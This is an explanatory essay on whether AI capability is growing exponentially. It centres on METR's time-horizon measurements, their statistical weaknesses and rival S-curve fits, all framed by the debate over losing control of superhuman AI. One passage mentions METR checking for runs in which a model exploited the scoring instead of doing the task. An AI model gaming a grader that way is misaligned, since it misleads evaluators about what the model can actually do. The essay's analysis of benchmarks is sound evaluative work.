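# Is AI capability already growing exponentially, and does concern about superhuman AI depend on it?

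## What "exponential" means when said of AI

Some researchers and writers fear that AI will surpass the best humans at most intellectual work, and that people will then lose control of it. Critics often answer that this fear assumes AI is growing exponentially, and that exponential growth never lasts. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed, in *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*, takes the argument to be, roughly, that exponential increases in computing power repeatedly improve AI's abilities until machines reach general intelligence within decades. Christoph Hartmann (2023) argues in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* that AI will soon run into limits of computing power, data and scientific progress, and that these limits lower the risk and give people more time to adapt.

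People who worry about superhuman AI mostly deny that their concern depends on exponential growth. They usually reply that AI need only keep improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses humans. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* makes this argument in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If it is right, the two sides could agree on the shape of the curve and still disagree about everything else. But both sides use "exponential" loosely, and it is hard to say what the concern depends on without first defining the word.

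### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Write y0 for its starting value, t for the time that has passed and d for the doubling time, the time it takes to double. Then

y = y0 · 2^(t/d)

After one doubling time the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after two it has quadrupled, and so on.

Growth can also follow other curves. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. An S-curve (also known as a sigmoid or logistic curve) starts out almost exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. Its inflection point is where it stops steepening and begins to flatten. Growth can also be faster than exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The table shows one example of each, all starting at 1 and reaching 2 after a year. Its S-curve is y = 10 / (1 + 9 · 2.25^(−t)).

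| Growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| S-curve | level off at 10 | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Exponential | double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster than exponential | multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

At year two the S-curve stands at 3.6 and the exponential at 4, a gap that noise in the measurements would hide. The S-curve gains the most during the third year, when it also passes its inflection point, so progress would look most impressive just as it began to slow.

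On an ordinary graph, where each step up the vertical axis adds the same amount, the linear row makes a straight line, and the last two rows both curve upward and look similar. The range of the vertical axis also makes the exponential seem to have a corner where it "takes off". If we extend the exponential row to year ten, where it reaches 1,024, the first five years look flat.

A logarithmic graph removes that illusion. Each step up its vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log2 y = log2 y0 + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. Exponential growth is therefore straight on this graph, and faster-than-exponential growth bends upward. The S-curve bends downward, but so does linear growth, which has no ceiling, so a downward bend is not enough to show that a ceiling is near.

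Nor does "faster than exponential" mean larger at every moment. The curve y = 6/(6 − t), of the type that mathematicians call hyperbolic, runs 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 6 over the same five years. It never rises above the linear row in that time, and then it shoots to infinity at year six. (No real quantity does that. The formula stops applying somewhere on the way.)

Both sides of the argument about AI use the example of bacteria in a dish. Hartmann points out that the bacteria multiply exponentially only until they reach the side. The companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses the same example to show how late anyone notices the steep part of the growth. If the bacteria double every hour, the colony takes a day or two to become visible and only hours more to cover the dish. Both are right about the bacteria, which follow an S-curve.

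### From doubling time to yearly factor

A doubling time of d months means that the quantity multiplies by 2^(12/d) in a year. Most of the doubling times that people quote for AI refer to the time horizon, a measure devised by the non-profit evaluator METR: the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI is predicted to succeed half the time. METR (2026) gives its long-run doubling time as 196 days, or seven months. Seven months makes 2^(12/7), about 3.3 times a year. (196 days is strictly nearer six and a half months, which would put the factor a little higher.)

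In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) gives a doubling time of three to four months for the years since 2024. He links to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about 10-fold a year (2^(12/3.6)).

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so modest disagreements about the doubling time lead to very large disagreements about future growth. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 380, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 104,000.

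### The strict meaning and the everyday one

In ordinary speech "exponential" means very fast, but in the strict sense growth can be exponential at any speed. Savings that earn 2% a year grow exponentially and take 35 years to double.

Growth can also be enormous without being exponential, which would require the same ratio of increase over each equal period. The companion page to the book illustrates how quickly AI has grown with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in three generations of OpenAI's language models. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, a thousandfold increase in about four years. But the ratio was far from constant, since the count grew 117-fold in less than a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3, then about 10-fold in almost three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

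Much of the public argument uses "exponential" in its everyday sense. *The Problem*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the case for concern, quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on when AI might reach a dangerous level of capability. He says "I'm a believer in exponentials" and names a range that begins the following year, but gives no quantity or doubling time.

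Critics do this too. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, claims that language models no longer showed the exponential improvements of 2022 and 2023. Part of its evidence is that GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for an earlier and cheaper model. Two error rates cannot show whether anything grows by a constant ratio. They could at most support the claim that progress had become slow, and the doubling times that Williams cites are evidence against that.

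### What is supposed to be growing

The philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about runaway machine intelligence, begins *Against the singularity hypothesis* by asking which quantity is claimed to be growing at an accelerating rate. The question is useful because claims about AI growth may refer to what goes into the systems, what they can do, or their effects on the world, and exponential growth in one of these does not show that the others are growing exponentially.

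The case for long runs of exponential growth is strongest for inputs, such as computing power and money. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a doubling about every two years. The *Summary* also reports that Thompson and colleagues compared hardware with results in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential improvements in hardware brought linear gains in performance.

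Exponential growth in computing power can produce linear gains in performance. If every doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount to a program's score, and computing power doubles every two years, the score rises in a straight line. So the argument that Ahmed attributes to the worried side is incomplete, because exponential growth in computing power does not by itself imply compounding abilities. The finding does not rule out exponential performance either, because whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that successive tenfold increases in the length of METR's tasks do not add equal amounts of difficulty for AI.

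Performance, or capability, is what an AI system can do, as shown by its results on tasks. This is normally what people mean, or should mean, when they ask whether AI is improving exponentially. Even in this sense, claims of exponential growth tend to widen from particular tasks to AI capabilities in general. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, opens by claiming that AI's ability to solve complex software tasks is growing exponentially and closes by claiming that AI capabilities are. The second claim is much broader, although the explainer discusses the gap between the two and points to similar trends in mathematics and other fields.

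Effects are changes outside the test, such as those in jobs, economic output and the pace of science. They can lag far behind AI's performance. Williams treats the arrival of superhuman AI and the transformation of the world as separate predictions, and notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. An economy growing at its usual few percent a year therefore doesn't prove that AI's performance is standing still, nor is a steep performance curve enough to forecast what the economy will do.

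### Humans as the yardstick

A score of 80% on a test means little unless you know what is on the test. One remedy is to measure the AI against people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, aims to express what AI systems can do "in terms of human capabilities" by timing people on the tasks that the AI will face. Those human times stay fixed as new models are tested, so a doubling of the measured horizon reflects a change in the AI rather than in the human baseline.

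An AI's measured time horizon depends on which people are timed on the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They start each task without prior context, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, and measured against that person, the same AI would appear to have a shorter horizon.

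If every human time is too long by the same factor c, the formula becomes y = c · y0 · 2^(t/d), so the starting value is wrong but the doubling time d is unaffected. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If more skilled people happened to take the harder tasks, however, the error would vary with task length, which could change the estimated doubling time more. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this. Still, a statement such as "the time horizon doubles every seven months" looks more reliable than one such as "this model can do twelve-hour tasks".

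Time horizons also have an upper limit as a measure, because nobody can time a human on a task that no human can do. According to the policymakers' explainer, they probably wouldn't mean much beyond tasks of about a year.

### Human-level and superhuman AI

Human-level AI matches skilled people across most intellectual tasks. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary. Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence or artificial superintelligence (ASI), substantially surpasses the best humans across most intellectual tasks.

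Published definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how much they cover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as Brookings quotes it, requires a computer system to far outdo human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". *The Problem* requires superiority in all capacities. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* requires it only in "all strategically relevant activities", such as economic, scientific and military ones, so an AI that wrote poor sonnets might meet the *Briefing*'s definition but not that of *The Problem*. A program that is superhuman only at chess meets none of these definitions.

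"Human-level" is the more awkward of the two labels. MIRI uses it too, but warns that it is a poor guide to what to expect, because weaker AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and stronger ones will fall well outside the human range. METR likewise calls AI's abilities "jagged" and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI may never be at human level in every skill at once. It can also pass through the human range in a single skill quickly. MIRI says that in Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

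### A premise and a piece of evidence

An argument needs a premise if its conclusion no longer follows without it. Supporting evidence is weaker stuff. Take it away and the conclusion becomes less likely, but other reasons may still hold it up. (Knocking out a needed premise does not show that the conclusion is false, either. It shows that this argument for it fails.)

Critics of the worry about superhuman AI describe the role of exponential growth differently. Ahmed treats it as a premise that drives the whole argument. Brookings says that apparent exponential growth is "part of the reason" for the industry's confidence that general intelligence is only years away, which makes it evidence about when general intelligence will arrive.

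Suppose that 6 marks human level in the table of curves. The fastest row reaches it at year two, the exponential halfway through the third year, the S-curve soon after year three and the linear row at year five. Someone who predicts only that AI will reach human level doesn't need to know which of these rows it is on, but someone who predicts that it will do so before year three does, because only the first two rows get there by then.

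If the mark is moved to 12, the linear row still reaches it, in year eleven, but the S-curve never does, because its ceiling is 10. The shape of the curve can therefore affect when AI reaches a given level and, if the ceiling is below that level, whether it gets there at all. The height of the ceiling can't be inferred from "all exponential growth ends". Hartmann seems to see this, since he adds that AI will hit its limits "quite soon". The worried side has to answer that claim much more than the general truth about exponentials.

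## The case that AI capability is growing exponentially

People who think AI capability is already growing exponentially usually point to one graph, which plots METR's time horizons for successive AI models against the models' release dates. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project consider this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

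METR had two reasons to measure the length of tasks. First, models reach top scores on ordinary benchmarks so quickly that these benchmarks are hard to use for comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025. Second, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that AI agents (models that act through tools such as a command line) often have the skills for each step of a job but struggle to carry out many steps in sequence.

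### How METR measures a time horizon

For its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR used 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. HCAST has 97 software tasks that take a person from one minute to 30 hours. One, which takes about an hour, is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research problems, each of which METR counts as eight hours of work.

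METR then timed skilled people on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person doesn't distort it much. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Failed attempts don't count, though they made up about half of all attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

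Next, each AI model attempts every task about eight times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. (Where a task produces a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.) This gives a success rate for each model on tasks of many different lengths. The rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the fall:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

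Here t is the length of a task and p is the probability that the model passes it. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. If t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use by hand in terms of odds:

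p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Finally, METR plots log h for the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

Suppose that a company releases model A and, 14 months later, model B, with these invented success rates:

| Task length | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 50% |
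| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

Model A passes two-hour tasks half the time, so its h is two hours. It passes 30-minute tasks 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. The ratio h/t is also 4, so β must be 1. This also fits the longer tasks, since the formula gives odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, at eight hours. Model B has the same β and an h of eight hours. Going from two hours to eight took two doublings in 14 months, so the doubling time is seven months. Real success rates are never this neat, and with more than two models the trend line has to run between the points instead of through all of them.

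A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon averages about a 50% success rate on such tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always passed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

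### From two seconds to a work week

The 2025 paper covers 12 leading models from 2019 to early 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. METR fitted a trend line to the models' horizons and found that they doubled every 207 days, or just under seven months. It then repeated the fit on 10,000 random samples of the tasks and runs to see how much the result depended on which ones were included. The middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 166 to 240 days.

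METR also found that an exponential fitted those data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. The time a task takes humans was also a good predictor of how hard the task is for AI. In a linear fit, the logarithm of that time accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate on each task.

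The evidence for the early part of the trend is weaker, because METR could measure models from before 2023 only by adding the very short SWAA tasks. As a check, METR fitted a trend to just the models from 2023 to 2025, without the SWAA tasks. It reports that this trend agrees with the one since 2019, though growth was about 20% faster in the later period.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), 31 of which take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR retested 14 of its earlier 33 models, and the new horizons generally fell within the old margins of error. It combined these new figures with the old ones for models it did not retest, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The combined figures give the 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019. Horizons have grown faster recently. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates from the new data that they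 have doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024.

Weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of what the larger set could measure. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a forecast that already seemed much too conservative in March. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. A doubling every seven months would have raised the record to about 6.4 hours in those two and a half months, which is within the interval for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 result alone is therefore consistent with either a sudden jump or the old trend.

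In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues published an update in November 2026 to address that limit. Its new task set, TH2, includes some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities and weaker results on work that needs judgment. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, gives the newest horizon. It reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly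 every 3.6 months.

These figures are second-hand, but they are plausible in light of METR's earlier ones. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 22-fold since o3. That is four and a half doublings in the 19 months between April 2025, when METR added o3 to its graph, and November 2026, or one every four months or so. (The tasks have changed in between, so the comparison is rough.)

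### Why the trend persuades people

The trend has lasted more than seven years, while the way companies build AI has changed a great deal. GPT-2 did little more than continue a piece of text. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained largely by trial and error with rewards to work through a problem at length before answering. The models' weaknesses have changed too. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its runs, compared with two for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4, though the tasks o1 failed were harder.

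So the trend does not seem to depend on any single technique or skill. Someone who expects it to stop soon has to explain why the next obstacle will be harder to overcome than the earlier ones. This doesn't prove the trend will continue, but METR's data show no sign of a slowdown so far.

The trend has also done well as a forecast, in the sense that its errors have been underestimates. In a note written nine months after the paper came out, one of its main authors at METR estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold since then. A seven-month doubling time predicts a factor of 2.4. The faster growth is evidence against a strict exponential, in which the doubling time would stay constant, and raises the separate question of whether progress is speeding up. But it is much stronger evidence against the view that growth would level off.

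Even a very large error in METR's time horizons would also make a fairly small difference to the forecast dates. If every figure were ten times too high, AI would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than the graph implies. That is just under two years if the doubling time is seven months, and one year if it is 3.6 months.

Some people object that a 50% success rate is too low to be useful, so METR also calculates 80% horizons. In the 2025 paper, these doubled every 204 days, nearly the same rate as the 50% horizons. They were four to six times shorter, so a model that could do an hour-long task half the time could do only 10- to 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. That difference is only two to two and a half doublings, so the 80% horizons lag the 50% horizons by a modest amount of time.

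The match between the two doubling times is less impressive than it looks. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, and its formula makes the 80% horizon equal to h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness of the curve. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate. The match therefore indicates that β has not drifted much over the years. In its note, METR acknowledges that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates, and adds that its method cannot yet measure 99% horizons, which would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

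### Weak points in the measurements

METR's own researchers have made many of the most detailed criticisms of the time horizon. According to a METR note on the statistics, the largest source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks, which often accounts for a factor of two in either direction. Before TH2, there were only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. A few tasks could therefore change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the 15% or so of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few RE-Bench problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always passed.

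A shortage of long tasks is most serious when a model can do nearly all of them. To find the task length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails, and it had few that Opus 4.6 usually fails. Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The interval extends up to 66 hours because the data contain little that would rule out a very long horizon. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's remedy is to build longer tasks, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for and TH2 now supplies.

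Longer tasks are also harder to time. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. According to the METR note, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest will tend to be those whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. The note's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

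METR's estimates also have a bias in the other direction, because ignoring people who tried a task and failed probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR says it leaves them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model. Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β, which made all the curves too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

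A stranger effect remains. METR's curve is almost certain that a strong model will pass very easy tasks, so an occasional failure on one of them forces the whole curve to become shallower. The note tests this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to nine, although its record had only improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. (The re-analysis by Nguyen and Fithian goes further and drops the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length.)

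These problems weaken the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 much more than the claim that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. METR's main answer to its critics is that its errors tend to affect all models alike, which barely changes the slope. Errors that affect only the newest models do change the slope, but they would have to be very large to cancel the growth. Horizons doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Cutting the 12 hours by 60%, the worst case for errors in task length, removes 1.3 of those doublings and lengthens the average doubling time by about a tenth.

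The faster trend since 2024 is more fragile because it covers fewer doublings, about seven in two years at 3.5 months each. Losing 1.3 of them would lengthen the doubling time by about a quarter, to a little over four months. That is still much shorter than seven months, but METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

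The remaining objection is that AI companies can inflate the measure, even without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that, when it was published, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. Most of these were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, which companies were already training their models to solve. Passing one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon.

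METR has some protection against outright cheating. It keeps most of its tasks private, and its staff look for runs in which a model has exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. But none of this prevents a company from training on similar tasks. According to the earlier METR note, companies can train on anything that software can grade, so it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance.

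Targeted training is a poor explanation for the whole trend since 2019. GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out years before METR's tasks existed, and a one-off boost from such training would raise the line without making it steeper. To look like exponential growth, the boost would have to keep multiplying with each generation of models. Targeted training could more easily explain part of the speed-up since 2024, when companies put much more effort into training on problems with checkable answers. In that case the models really would have improved at those problems, and the graph would be misleading only if read as a measure of AI's abilities in general.

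## The case that the curve is an S and will flatten

Hardly anyone expects METR's trend to go on forever. If the time horizon started at a work week and doubled every seven months, it would reach the length of a human career in about six and a half years. Soon after that, something would probably stop the growth or make the measure meaningless. People who think the curve is an S usually make the stronger claim that the slowdown is close or has already begun.

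### Where the limits could come from

Growth in AI capability uses up computing power, data, money and new ideas, and any of these could run short.

If a company spent $1 billion on training a model and tripled the sum every year, it would be spending $243 billion a year after five years and over $2 trillion after seven, roughly the yearly output of Canada. These figures are invented, but growth by any fixed yearly multiple would eventually reach that level. Computing power depends not only on money but also on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

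Data may run out sooner. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that part of a larger training budget should go to more data, but the world's supply of good writing is finite. Companies have partly got around this by training models on problems whose answers software can check, so that the models' own attempts become training material. Nobody knows how many more such workarounds exist. Ideas can also get scarcer. For decades, drug companies spent more and more on each new drug, even as their laboratory tools improved.

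*METR time horizons now 10x year* applies this kind of reasoning to the recent speed-up and forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 from about 10-fold a year toward the older pace of about threefold. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, started as a small part of companies' spending on computing power, so they could multiply it quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can only grow about as fast as the whole budget. Growth at the older pace would still be exponential, so the curve would not yet have reached a plateau.

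Stanford's AI100 project, a study of AI planned to run for a century, reported in November 2026 that scaling (improving models with more computing power and data) is hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*.

None of these limits comes with a date, and Hartmann wrote "quite soon" in 2023. GPT-4, released that March, had a time horizon of four minutes by Fithian's account, and the newest models have reached a work week, which is 600 times as long. Anyone who claims more than that growth must end someday needs either a good account of the limits or a visible bend in the data.

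### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the bend is already there. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, took METR's horizons for 15 models that led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted this curve:

h = γ · σ(δ1 · d + δ2)

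Here d is a model's release date, h is its 50% horizon, and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula, which rises from 0 to 1. So γ is the ceiling, while δ1 and δ2 set how steeply and when the curve rises. A computer searched for the three values that minimized the average squared gap between the curve and the measured horizons.

The best fit has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. On this reading, the rapid progress since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 is the middle stretch of the S, where growth is close to linear.

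The inflection date also implies a rough ceiling, because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-5, from August, had one of 137 minutes. That puts the halfway mark near two hours and the ceiling near four.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

A curve fit gives no reason why growth should stop. Ge and colleagues therefore built a second model, which separates the abilities of the base model from what reasoning adds:

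horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

The fit determines the constants γ1 and γ2. For a model without reasoning, the last term is zero, so the bracket equals 1. The researchers multiply the two parts because they think reasoning amplifies what a base model can already do and would add little to a weak one.

They then let base models and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. The fit puts the inflection point for base models on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. In this fit, gains from base models began to slow just as reasoning took over. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens after that.

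Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about S-curves that flatten one after another at even intervals. Suppose three such curves each double every year until they near their inflection points. Their product at first grows eightfold a year (2 × 2 × 2). It grows fourfold a year after the first curve flattens, twofold after the second, and hardly at all after the third. Someone with a few years of noisy data from the middle of this process could easily mistake the product for a single exponential.

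In the theorem, growth slows each time a curve flattens, but METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024. The fitted model accounts for this speedup better because its reasoning term only takes effect starting with o1-preview.

The airspeed record followed such a sequence. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each improved until they neared their limits, and then a better technology took over. The sequence stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. The blogger Scott Alexander gives this example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay that mostly argues against forecasts of flattening.

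A lot therefore depends on how many curves there are. The theorem assumes that number, so it cannot show that reasoning is the last big advance. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge how likely that is.

### Testing the two forecasts

The simple S-curve appears to fit far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. The model with two S-curves has an error of 204, and a version with two exponentials instead has the largest error, at 2,875. If the horizons are in minutes, which seems likely from the size of these numbers, the simple S-curve is typically off by about five minutes and METR's exponential by about 18.

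But measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. A curve that put it at two minutes would be wrong by a factor of 60 but add only about 4 to the sum of squared errors. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% would add almost 190. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so the line was not meant to minimize errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair" for this reason.

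They also acknowledge that they measured the errors on the same 15 models they used to fit the curves. This gives the S-curve an advantage, because it has three adjustable numbers and an exponential has two. An S-curve with an enormous ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best S-curve can always fit at least as well as the best exponential when both minimize the same error. A better test is which curve best predicts models left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares its candidate curves this way.

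The simple S-curve soon failed that test, because new models exceeded its ceiling of about four hours. On 4 February 2026, the day before the preprint's date, METR added GPT-5.2 to its graph. That model's horizon was about six hours, judging by Understanding AI's remark that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon later that month was twice as long.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its 95% interval is 5.3 hours. It also doesn't depend mainly on long tasks whose lengths were poorly measured. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that capping every task's length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by only 10–15%.

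The second model took longer to fail, but its forecasts were also too low. Doubling o3's 110 minutes every seven months gives just under eight hours by early July 2026, when the second model was still close to METR's line. Opus 4.6 had passed that figure in February. By November, when growth should have been flattening under that model, the horizon was around a work week, while the seven-month exponential gave only about 12 hours.

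How much this damages the paper depends on which of its claims is meant. Ge and colleagues write that they do not aim "to establish a rigorous forecast", that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that the data alone cannot rule out either possibility. Yet they also write in their abstract that the data do not support exponential growth, even over shorter periods, and the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference has the blunter title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. This bolder claim has held up poorly, but they are right that a good exponential fit doesn't rule out an S-curve, and a little algebra shows why.

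### Why early data cannot decide

Take an exponential E and an S-curve S that start out together, and let K be the S-curve's ceiling:

E = y0 · 2^(t/d)

S = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the two curves coincide. The second formula can be rearranged into

1 − S/E = S/K

The left side is how far the S-curve has dropped below the exponential, as a fraction of the exponential. The right side is how much of its ceiling the S-curve has reached. The two are always equal, so an S-curve that is 10% of the way to its ceiling is 10% below the exponential. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the numbers are as follows:

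| S-curve | Exponential | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.01 hours | 1% |
| 10 hours | 11.1 hours | 10% |
| 25 hours | 33.3 hours | 25% |
| 50 hours | 100 hours | 50% |
| 75 hours | 300 hours | 75% |
| 90 hours | 900 hours | 90% |

The bend in an S-curve can stay hidden until the curve is halfway to its ceiling. At that point the curve is 50% below the exponential, but this factor of two is often the size of METR's error bars. METR warns that when the data cover only the left side of an S, tiny differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

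Halfway is a rule of thumb. Errors that differ from model to model partly cancel out across a long series, which could reveal the bend sooner. Errors that shift every horizon by the same factor, such as ErnestScribbler's 2.3, don't hide the bend. But nobody knows the true slope of the exponential beforehand, and a fitted line will tilt to match some of the bend, which makes it harder to see.

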